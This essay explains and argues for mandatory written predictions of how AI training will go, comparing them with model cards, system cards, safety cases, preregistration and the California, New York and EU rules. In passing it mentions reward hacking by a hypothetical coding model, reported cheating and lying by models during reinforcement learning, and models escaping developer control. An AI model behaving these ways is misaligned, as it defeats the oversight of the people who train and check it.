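# Mandatory safety documentation of how AI models are trained, and how it could be enforced

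## What a training account is and how it differs from existing documentation

A training account is a written statement, made before or during training, of how the developer expects training to go, what behaviour should result, and why. Nearly all the safety documentation that AI developers write now concerns a model that already exists. They publish short summaries of what a model is for and long reports on how it did in tests, and some prepare formal arguments that it is safe enough to release. Under the proposal for mandatory accounts, anyone who trains a model would have to write one, even for a small academic project, and someone else would check that they had.

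### How a model gets its behaviour

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A large language model has billions of weights. At the start, the weights are random and the model's output is noise. To train the model, developers need data, an objective (a numerical measure of how wrong an output is) and a procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

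For a language model the first stage is pretraining, which according to Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) consists of predicting the next word across massive amounts of text. Suppose the text reads "the ship left the harbour". Given the first four words, the model assigns a probability to every word it knows. If "harbour" gets probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when the model is certain and right and grows as p shrinks. The training software then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and applies a small correction:

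new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The same thing happens with the next passage, and the next, over trillions of words for the largest models.

Developers then fine-tune the model, continuing the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards success, and the adjustments make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the scores come from human judgements of the model's answers. Each stage can alter what an earlier one produced, which is why Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, see value in recording the training process and tests for each stage separately.

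Developers do not write a model's behaviour directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models built this way learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", and even the patterns they use to sort their inputs are found in training. A programmer who wants banking software to refuse overdrafts writes a line of code that refuses them, and a colleague can find that line and check it. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse to help a poisoner has to choose examples and rewards under which refusing scores well, then hope that the chatbot also refuses when it gets requests nobody thought of. The report adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. So before training, a developer has an expectation, which may be a good one, about what the data, objective and procedure will produce.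 A training account is a written record of that expectation.

### The four parts of a training account

A complete account has four parts:

- the behaviour wanted, including what the model should refuse or avoid;
- the reasons to expect this particular training to produce that behaviour;
- the ways it could go wrong;
- the observations that would show the expectation was false.

Suppose a graduate student plans to use reinforcement learning to make a small language model better at programming. The model will write functions, automatic tests will run them, and every passed test will earn a reward. The student wants the model to write code that solves the problem as described, and to say plainly when it can't. The student expects this to work because the model already writes passable code, so training only has to favour its better attempts, and because the tests are varied enough to make a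 real solution the easiest way to pass. However, the model could learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning memorised answers. To catch this, the student sets aside other tests that don't affect the reward, and writes that a gap of more than ten percentage points between the pass rates on the two sets of tests, at any point in training, would show the expectation to be false.

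Writing this much down already reveals a fault in the plan. The model gets no reward for admitting failure, so the stated reasons support only half of the behaviour the student wants, and training may well remove the other half.

Large developers already write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out at length the values and conduct the company hopes for in its Claude models. On Posit's reading, it matters mostly after pretraining, when answers that follow it count as successes. Anthropic concedes in the document that some of its intentions may not be realised, and that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The document covers the first part of a training account and touches on the third. But its long argument for putting safety first only gives reasons why Claude ought to accept human correction. A claim that a given training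 run will make Claude accept it needs separate reasons.

The part about falsifying observations most closely resembles preregistration, in which researchers publicly register their predictions and methods before running an experiment. Without it, a researcher can see the data, form a hypothesis to fit, and wrongly remember having expected the result all along. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls this postdiction, notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and argues that they should.

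Some AI researchers already record their plans or predictions in advance without being asked. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a study of models small enough for very cheap chips, registered its analysis plan with a public registry on 13 August 2026, eleven days before the earliest training run in its results. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains through pretraining, committed every threshold and directional prediction to version control, which keeps a history of changes, before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it. A ledger published afterwards marks each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The one prediction for an early pilot failed, and all four for a later grid of runs passed. The researchers also trained three further copies of the model and left them unexamined so that predictions about them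 could stay open.

A public registry is stronger proof of timing than a private history, which its holder can rewrite. More importantly, both studies forecast research findings. A training account would take the same form but cover the model's conduct, including harmful conduct unrelated to the research question.

### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and safety cases

Winecoff and Bogen counted 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models, systems and processes. The table compares a training account with the four formats that come up most often in arguments about safety.

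| Document | Who writes it | When | For whom | Describes or predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Creators of a dataset | Before, during and after data collection | The creators and later users of the data | Describes a dataset |
| Model card | Whoever releases a model | At release | Users, other developers, policymakers, people the model affects | Describes a finished model |
| System card | A large developer | At the launch of a new model | Customers, researchers, officials, the public | Describes a finished model, with some findings from its training |
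| Safety case | The developer | Throughout development in older industries; mostly before deployment in AI | A regulator or other evaluator | Predicts that a system will be safe enough in a given use |
| Training account | Whoever trains the model | Before or during training | The trainers and whoever checks their work | Predicts what training will produce |

Of the existing kinds of documentation, datasheets are the closest to a training account in when they are written. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions run from why someone created the dataset to who will maintain it. The researchers ask dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer them as they work, while they can still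 change course. They word the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the process because much of its purpose is to make creators reflect. All of this would carry over to a training account, but the subject would be different. A datasheet can record that a collection of photographs contains few dark-skinned faces, but it contains no forecast of what a particular model will do after training on them.

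Model cards arrive later. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model. They were reacting to systems such as commercial face recognition, whose errors came to light only after people had been using them, and they wanted developers to break test results down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The card has nine sections:

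- model details
- intended use
- factors that affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The section on intended use is forward-looking, but it covers only what people should do with the model. The format also lets developers leave out details about training. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide, and they did not want the card to force companies to reveal proprietary techniques. A training account needs both kinds of detail, because the reasons for expecting a behaviour depend on them.

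Model-sharing platforms promote model cards, and *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) calls them the primary way for developers to tell users about a model. It found that developers focus on capability and reliability and neglect matters such as fairness and user autonomy. *MetaGAI* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that evaluation and limitation sections are often missing or incomplete.

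System cards are the much longer reports that large developers issue with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to about 210 pages, of which the section on training data and process takes up less than one. In that section, Anthropic lists the broad sources of data and adds that the training after pretraining "aimed at" an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution, but gives no reason to think the training would achieve this. The tests are of the final version of the model unless otherwise stated. Several pages review the training, including cases of cheating and lying in the practice environments that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, but they report what the company found and not what it had expected to find.

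The company usually writes this little about training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the preceding models in the series, listed their architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, although their system card was long. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's card (Mowshowitz, 2026), covered the section on training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why it matters when a test was built. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI revised the section on alignment (how far the model behaves as its developer intends), partly to clarify which of the tests it had built after training. A test built after training has the advantage that it can't have shaped the training, but a developer who has already seen the model may unintentionally choose a test that it will pass. Naming tests in advance in a training account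 avoids that kind of selection, but a developer could then train the model to pass them. A careful developer would therefore want both kinds of test, and a reader would want to know which was which.

Safety cases are the hardest of the four to tell apart from a training account, because both contain a prediction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI. In this version, the developer first names the outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and then argues that the chance of catastrophe over a set period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A regulator or industry committee assesses the argument. The prediction is about a system that already exists and the setting in which it will operate.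 The paper concentrates on decisions to deploy, but says the framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

This focus on deployment departs from older practice. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers traditionally begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for keeping the term "safety case" but dropping most of that history. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. A training account would supply some of what they find missing, because it would record what the developer thought before the model existed. It would also require less than a safety case, since its author would only have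 to state what they expect and how they would find out if they were wrong, without showing that the risk is acceptable.

Feakins and colleagues would probably consider a training account insufficient on its own. They object to other researchers' suggestion of a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another and splitting them up hides this. Their objection is a good one against any training account that its author completes before fine-tuning and never updates.

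### Documents that exist, documents that someone sees, documents that everyone sees

A duty to write a training account could mean different things depending on who can read it. Winecoff and Bogen separate documentation from transparency because a company may keep complete records that no outsider sees, and what it publishes may leave out the most relevant parts.

The lightest duty requires only that the developer write the document and keep it on file. Most of the benefit then comes from writing it, as with the student who noticed the gap in the reward, and some comes from the chance that an investigator will ask for it after an accident. Until then, nobody outside the developer can tell whether the document exists or whether it was written last week. A simple partial remedy is for the developer to deposit a cryptographic hash with a third party. The hash is a short string computed from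 the text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes a word. It proves that the text existed by a certain date without revealing its contents.

A stronger duty requires the developer to show the account to a particular reader, such as a conference reviewer, a funder or a regulator, who can keep it confidential. Safety cases and clinical trials both work this way. Gebru and colleagues offered clinical trials as a parallel for their datasheets. Before a drug trial starts in the United States, an institutional review board and the Food and Drug Administration must examine the evidence of the drug's relative safety and the design of the trial. Since the proposal for training accounts includes a check by somebody else, the developer must at least show the account to such a reader or deposit it in some way.

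Publication goes furthest, and would let anyone compare the forecast with the resulting model. But developers would have a motive to remove commercially sensitive details, and a frank description of how training could go wrong might help someone who wanted it to go wrong. Companies already deal with this by keeping a full version and publishing a redacted one. Anthropic's system card, for example, links to a redacted version of a risk report from August 2026.

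Whichever of these forms the duty takes, there are three possible positions on who should have to write a training account. The first is that everyone who trains a model should, whatever the model's size or purpose. The second is that only some should, depending on a measure such as the computing power used, the model's abilities or its intended use. The third is that nobody should have to, and developers should decide for themselves what is worth writing down.

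## The case for requiring an account of every trained model

There are five separate arguments for making every developer write a training account:

- writing forces the developer to think before training;
- developers need the habit before the stakes are high;
- nobody knows in advance which model will surprise its makers;
- a large collection of predictions would show how well anyone understands training;
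- a universal rule is harder to evade than one with a threshold.

Some of these are about the act of writing and others are about the finished document, a distinction Winecoff and Bogen draw for AI documentation in general.

### Thinking before training

The argument from forethought rests on the assumptions that developers leave important choices unexamined until something makes them stop, and that it is better to stop before training than after. The second assumption is easy to defend. The student in the programming example could easily have added a reward for admitting failure before training, but adding it afterwards requires another training run. Records are also worse when they are written later. As Winecoff and Bogen point out, nobody can deduce the whole development process from the finished system, and it may be very hard to reconstruct later.

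Most of the evidence that developers need something to make them stop comes from preregistration. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues wrote a short form for machine learning researchers and watched six PhD students use it (*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, 2023). Before any training, the researcher fixes the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods to compare against. After choosing a final model, but before trying it on the test data, the researcher records how training went and what changed. Each student used the form in a 90-minute session while building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey data.

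The students had trouble with the part of the form that came before training. Several listed options instead of choosing one, and the researchers had to remind them to commit. One student planned to fill gaps in the data with the average answer and later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the average because of the form. Hofman and colleagues call the effect "forced reflection" and think several students might otherwise have overestimated how well their models worked. Five of the six students saw benefits in the procedure, but half the group described going back to the test data if the result disappointed them, which could spoil the result unless they reported it.

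Other researchers have tried a stricter version. Workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had reviewers accept papers before the authors ran their experiments. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) and proposed different questions for different kinds of paper. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) considered whether the field should make it compulsory.

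Preregistration still falls well short of a universal training account. Hofman and colleagues recommend their form for researchers who need a valid estimate of performance on new data. They don't aim it at exploratory work, which a universal duty would cover. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) notes that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research. More importantly, the form has no space for what the researcher expects to happen, so a researcher could complete it honestly without considering whether the model might do harm.

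### Forming the habit early

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, argue against putting off safety engineering. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. Their cautionary example is the internet, which began as an academic tool designed without security in mind and is still insecure after decades of patches.

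For training accounts, the argument is that people who have written them for harmless models will know how to write one for a dangerous model. This assumes that the skill carries over from small models to large ones, and that people keep thinking as they write instead of copying last year's account. The 75% figure describes the development of a single system, so it better supports writing the account before training than starting with harmless models. The internet is a closer parallel because its designers were also working on something that looked unimportant at the time.

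Hofman and colleagues offer some support from their own use of preregistration. They found that preregistering led them to decide more of an analysis in advance, and that with practice they got better at judging what was worth deciding early. The format would also need time to mature, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue about safety methods in general. Their example is a proof of the four colour theorem that passed expert review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. If training accounts have a similar flaw, it would be better to find it on student projects.

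The closest existing tool for building such a habit is the X-risk sheet, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduces for use with safety research papers. An X-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The sheet has fifteen questions, some of which need only a tick. Researchers explain how their work would reduce existential risk, which hazards it addresses directly, and which background factors it improves, such as safety culture or monitoring tools. They also describe a future scenario in which the research prevents a sudden, large loss of life, or is at least highly beneficial.

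The author then ticks any of four weaknesses that apply: the findings are fragile, practical systems are unlikely ever to do the task much better than people, the approach depends heavily on human reliability, or it greatly reduces capability or economic value. Most of the remaining questions are about whether the work makes AI safer faster than it makes AI more capable. In one, the author must name a way the work could hasten the danger, because Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to identify their own weak points. They supply completed sheets as examples. In one, for a paper on teaching AI agents to behave morally in text adventure games, the researchers concede that speeding up a software library to run their experiments contributed to general capabilities.

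Hendrycks and Mazeika offer the sheet as a tool and don't propose making it compulsory. It covers safety research, which excludes most trained models, and is about how a line of research will affect advanced AI in the future. An author could train ten models for a paper and fill in the sheet without predicting how any of them will behave. The closest it comes to an account of training is a suggestion, under the opening question, that authors indicate what would change their minds.

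### Not knowing which model will surprise

A rule that covers only some models has to identify them before training. If a model the rule leaves out turns out to be surprising, there will be no account of its training when somebody needs one. The argument for covering every model therefore depends on the empirical claim that some important surprises come from models that looked safe beforehand. It also depends on an account being useful when such a surprise occurs.

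*Natural Ungrokking* is useful evidence that requiring an account of every trained model would help. The researchers trained a very small language model, with 11.5 million weights, on text from the web. By step 925 of training, it had learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and it got 94% of such tests right on examples outside its training data. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the data still contained evidence for the rule. The change did not show up in the training error. The researchers saw it because they kept testing for the rule throughout the run. A developer who writes down beforehand which abilities should survive training has a reason to keep testing for them too. Losing a rule about pronouns harms nobody, though, so the study is much weaker evidence that small models produce surprises that matter.

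Surprises can also come after release, and these are the concern of Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. They criticise model cards for leaving out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expect of it, and what evidence would challenge those expectations. Their alternative, the Reward Report, has six sections:

- basic details of the system;
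- what it optimises and why;
- the people and institutions it affects;
- how the designers built it;
- how they tested it;
- how they will maintain it.

In the section on what the system optimises, designers list known failure modes, which are earlier cases in the same field where a system earned its reward without doing what people wanted, and explain how theirs avoids them. In the maintenance section, they name the events that should make them reopen the report, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold, and log every change. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot designed to improve from user feedback. Their questions included how often Meta would retrain it and which outputs, if any, would lead Meta to take it offline.

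Of the three proposals, this one has the most in common with a training account. But Gilbert and colleagues wrote it for systems in use that developers keep updating. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper by four of the same researchers, presents it as public policy for reinforcement learning systems in particular. A student's model that never leaves the laboratory has no users to consult and may have no maintenance plan. The proposal's entry on failures also covers those that people have already seen, whereas a training account should include failures that its author can imagine but has not seen.

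### Learning from many predictions

A single account is poor evidence of how well anyone understands training. If a developer gives a failure a 10% chance and it happens, the developer may have been wrong or just unlucky. With a large collection of accounts, someone could check whether about one in ten of the failures that developers rated at 10% occurred. If three in ten did, developers are too confident.

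The size of the collection matters. With n independent predictions that each have probability p, the share that come true will typically differ from p by about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 10%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with ten predictions, 3 with a hundred and just under 1 with a thousand. A hundred predictions could expose gross overconfidence, but it would take a thousand to tell a true rate of 10% from one of 12% or 13% with much confidence. Predictions about models built on the same base model may fail together, so in practice more predictions would be needed.

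Individual developers can also be scored with the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Volunteers could supply a thousand predictions without a universal duty, but they are unlikely to be typical. Hofman and colleagues worry that the researchers who choose to preregister may already be the careful ones, and that those who would gain most won't take part. Researchers may also leave disappointing studies unpublished, along with the predictions they made for them. A duty that applied to every run, including the failures, would correct for both problems if developers also had to report the outcomes.

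The predictions would have to be precise enough to score. Some researchers already make predictions like this. *Natural Ungrokking* lists 42, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were impossible to score because a measurement or intervention had not worked properly. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on how different models represent the same things, reports every failed prediction from its experiments. But to judge whether developers are overconfident, readers would also need a probability for each prediction.

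### A rule without a threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, or to make their work appear to fall below it. They might split one training run into two, start from somebody else's model and count only their own computation, or call a product a research project. None of this would help them avoid a rule that covers every model. Such a rule is also easier to check. A conference organiser can see whether a paper on a new model comes with an account, but would struggle to verify how much computation was used in training.

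A rule covering every trained model still needs a definition of training. Fitting a straight line to ten points is training in a sense, but few people would want it documented. If the definition excludes such cases, some developers will claim that it excludes their work too, though nobody training a large language model could plausibly claim this. That also weakens the case for a universal rule, because a rule with a very low threshold would be almost as hard to evade as one with no threshold, and would spare the smallest projects.

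Developers can also evade a universal rule by writing an account that contains no useful information. Removing the threshold doesn't prevent this, and may encourage it among developers who see no risk in their models.

### A one-page account for a medical summariser

Suppose a student wants to fine-tune an open language model with 8 billion weights to turn doctors' notes on a hospital stay into take-home instructions for the patient. The training data are 5,000 notes, each paired with the instructions a clinician wrote. Software has already removed names and dates. A first draft of the account might look like this.

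| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training | Three passes through the 5,000 notes and their instructions. |
| Behaviour wanted | The model states only facts that are in the note, in words a patient can follow. It reveals nothing about patients in the training data. |
| Reasons to expect it | The model already summarises ordinary text fairly well. The clinicians' instructions give it examples of the right content, length and tone. |
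| Expected course of training | The error on notes outside the training data falls on every pass. Most of the gain in fluency comes on the first. |
| Failure 1: more invented facts (60%) | The clinicians knew things that were not in the notes, so the model may learn to add plausible details. |
| Test for failure 1 | The original and the trained model each summarise the same 30 notes, none of them from the training data. A clinician counts unsupported facts without knowing which model wrote what. A rise of 25% or more counts as failure. |
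| Failure 2: leaked patient details (20%) | The model may memorise details from the instructions and repeat them to other people. |
| Test for failure 2 | A second copy gets the same training plus 40 invented patients, each with a random four-digit code in the instructions but not in the note. The student then checks how highly the copy ranks each true code among all 10,000. More than four codes in the top 1% counts as failure. |

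The numbers are illustrative, but both worries are well founded. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model of this size on clinicians' writing for the same task. Clinicians who didn't know which model they were judging found 57 unsupported or contradicted statements after training, compared with 29 before. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11. The training also made the summaries more fluent, so a student who only skimmed them would probably have thought the model had improved.

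Models can leak the data they were trained on. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose disease from 10,000 hospital records. One model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information, such as names and dates, across 10,000 outputs. The researchers had deliberately left identifying details in the records, but they doubt that removing them with software is enough, because a detection tool missed 30 in a sample of 200 outputs. In another of their models, verbatim copying rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while the error on other patients' records kept falling until the seventh. Training could therefore go exactly as the student expected while the model memorised patients' records.

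In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain when a model is likely to memorise a detail. They planted four-digit codes in the answers a model learned to give bank customers. When the customer's message also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from the message and could barely recall it from training, even after 64 appearances. The model had to memorise the code when the message left it out, and after 16 appearances it typically ranked the true code first among the 10,000 possible codes.

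Together, these results suggest that both of the student's failures occur because the clinicians' instructions contain facts missing from the notes. The student can address both before training by deleting those facts from the instructions, and might then lower the probabilities to 30% for inventing more facts and 10% for leaking. If neither happened, the Brier score would be (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. If the model still invented more facts but leaked nothing, the score would be (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to both.

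The codes go into a second copy partly because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that planting more secrets can make the others easier to recover. They also recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another, to separate copying from memory. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models trained on health records, adds two useful controls. One is a set of patients who were never in the training data, whose secrets the model should recover only by chance. The other is a model that the researchers deliberately overtrained. Their test recovered nearly all of that model's secrets, so the faint signal from the ordinary model probably reflected weak memorisation rather than a poor test.

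Checking for invented facts takes longer. A thorough check of one long hospital summary takes about half an hour, according to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024). At that rate, a clinician would need 30 hours to check the student's 60 summaries, although take-home instructions may take less time. If no clinician is available, the account should record that nobody will run the test.

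### What works without a reader

The argument from forethought doesn't strictly need a reader, since the student could correct the training data without showing the page to anyone. But the best evidence for it comes from sessions in which two researchers sat with each student and reminded some of them to make decisions. People writing alone may be vaguer. Good habits may also depend on someone checking. One student interviewed by Hofman and colleagues pointed out that a determined researcher could register a plan and then depart from it unnoticed. If developers learn that nobody reads their accounts, they may get into the habit of just filling in the form.

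The argument from surprise depends partly on someone other than the developer reading the account. A developer who has named a failure and a test can run the test alone, but a reader may think of failures the developer missed. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on summaries from an AI tool built into a hospital records system. When they reported inaccuracies, missing or confusing information came up more often than invented facts. The student's page doesn't mention omissions, and its test counts only unsupported facts, so a model could pass by leaving out half the note. A clinician who read the page before training would have a good chance of noticing this.

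Nobody can learn from many predictions unless someone collects the accounts, obtains the outcomes and scores the predictions against them. That person also needs to trust the dates on the accounts, so developers would have to file each account in a public registry or deposit a hash of it.

A universal rule is hard to evade only if someone at least checks that each account exists. A program could do this, but it would also pass an account that makes no real predictions. To catch those, someone has to compare the account with what the developer did. Hofman and colleagues similarly expect preregistration to work only if readers and reviewers take the time to compare the study with the plan.

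## The case for a narrower duty, and the case for none

Few people can check an account of a model's training well, so supporters of a narrower duty want them to focus on the models that could do the most damage. People who oppose any such duty object to what a compulsory account would reveal, to the government forcing people to write it, or to the trust readers might place in it.

### Reasons to exempt most developers

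In September 2025, California's legislators relied on the argument that risk is concentrated when they passed SB 53, the state's law on the most powerful AI models. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they aim to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The student's medical summariser might mislead hundreds of patients about their medicines without doing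 any of these things.

Universalists can cite the same findings in reply, because the legislators conceded there that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. It must take into account whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them. Even if a review extends the law to later models, it can't recover what someone expected of an earlier one.

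The argument from attention is partly arithmetic. If an expert needs two days to read an account and check it against the results, ten experts could check about a thousand a year. Checking the account of a tiny model that can no longer use pronouns would leave them less time for one that can break into computer networks. Universalists answer that officials needn't read everything developers must write. A supervisor could check a student's account and a reviewer could check a paper's, while a regulator read all the accounts of the most powerful models and a random sample of the rest. That is a reasonable answer, but most accounts would then get a fairly light check.

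Supporters of a narrower duty also want to exempt research. Researchers often train models to see what happens, and one experiment may involve hundreds of small models that differ in a single setting. Writing a separate account of each would be absurd. A universalist would allow one account for the whole batch, and would accept "I don't know" wherever it was true. Across many forecasts, honest answers like this would show what nobody understands about training. But researchers could also give that answer to avoid thinking about the question.

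### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A standard rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

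operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × word fragments processed

If the student's 5,000 pairs of notes and instructions average 1,000 word fragments per pair, three passes through them come to 15 million fragments. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model then takes about 7 × 10^17 operations. The student would have to repeat the fine-tuning about 140 million times to reach California's threshold.

A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these seven items concerns training. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also write:

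- a public framework, reviewed every year, that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, decide on release, involve outside assessors, protect the model's weights and respond to incidents;
- summaries, in each transparency report, of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played;
- a summary for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the models internally.

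A system card that contains the required information satisfies the duty to publish a transparency report. SB 53 has no general exemption for universities, and a large university easily takes in more than $500 million a year. Universities aren't covered because they don't train models with close to 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act originally applied only where training had also cost more than $100 million in computing, but the final version adopts California's two levels, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments in March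 2026. From 1 January 2027, developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on risk management and report safety incidents. The heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework, apply to the large developers, Davis Polk notes. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so New York could become more specific than California about what developers write.

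### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act (2024) covers models trained with far less computation than California's threshold. Its lower tier applies to general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggested that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The upper tier applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

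Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on the duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original developer trained the student's model on 15 trillion word fragments, the training took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, a million times as many as the student's fine-tuning.

The student would be exempt anyway. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, nor to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers also don't have to write the technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they release it under a free and open licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open models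 with systemic risk don't qualify for this exemption, which is based on the view that open models are already transparent because anyone can examine them. Universalists can fairly object that the weights contain the result of training but no record of what the developer expected, and that researchers still can't predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights.

Other developers of general-purpose models must write the documentation listed in Annex XI of the Act, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, on request. It covers:

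- the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, architecture, size, release and licence;
- the training process, with "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made";
- what the model is designed to optimise for;
- where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias;
- the computation, training time and energy used.

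For a model with systemic risk, the developer also documents its evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing and the adaptations it made to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning.

Developers can show compliance with these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a form for the Annex XI information, with a separate entry for how and why the developer made its main design choices. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter must write a general framework and a report on each model. The report includes the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and a detailed justification for considering its risks acceptable.

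### How close the laws come to a training account

No law described here requires a developer to predict how a particular training run will turn out, but several require some of the information needed to make such a prediction.

| Part of a training account | SB 53, large developers | EU Act, Annex XI | EU Code, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour wanted | Intended uses and restrictions | Intended tasks; what the model optimises for | Principles to follow; topics to refuse |
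| Reasons to expect it from this training | Nothing | Rationale and assumptions behind design choices | How the developer trained the model |
| Ways it could go wrong | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Limitations found in testing, for systemic-risk models | Scenarios for each systemic risk |
| Observations that would show the expectation was false | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Nothing | Conditions under which the justification for release would fail |
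| When it must be ready | At release | When the model goes on the market | When the model goes on the market, for the model report |

Annex XI comes closest to requiring developers to give their reasons. If it applied to the student, the entry on design choices would list the clinicians' instructions as training data, explain that they were used because they have the right content and tone, and state the assumption that the instructions contain nothing missing from the notes. Writing that assumption down might well have led the student to check it and find the fault. However, the documentation is not required until the model goes on the market, so a developer can write the assumptions after seeing the results. A developer can also state an assumption too vague for any result to contradict, such as that good data would produce helpful answers.

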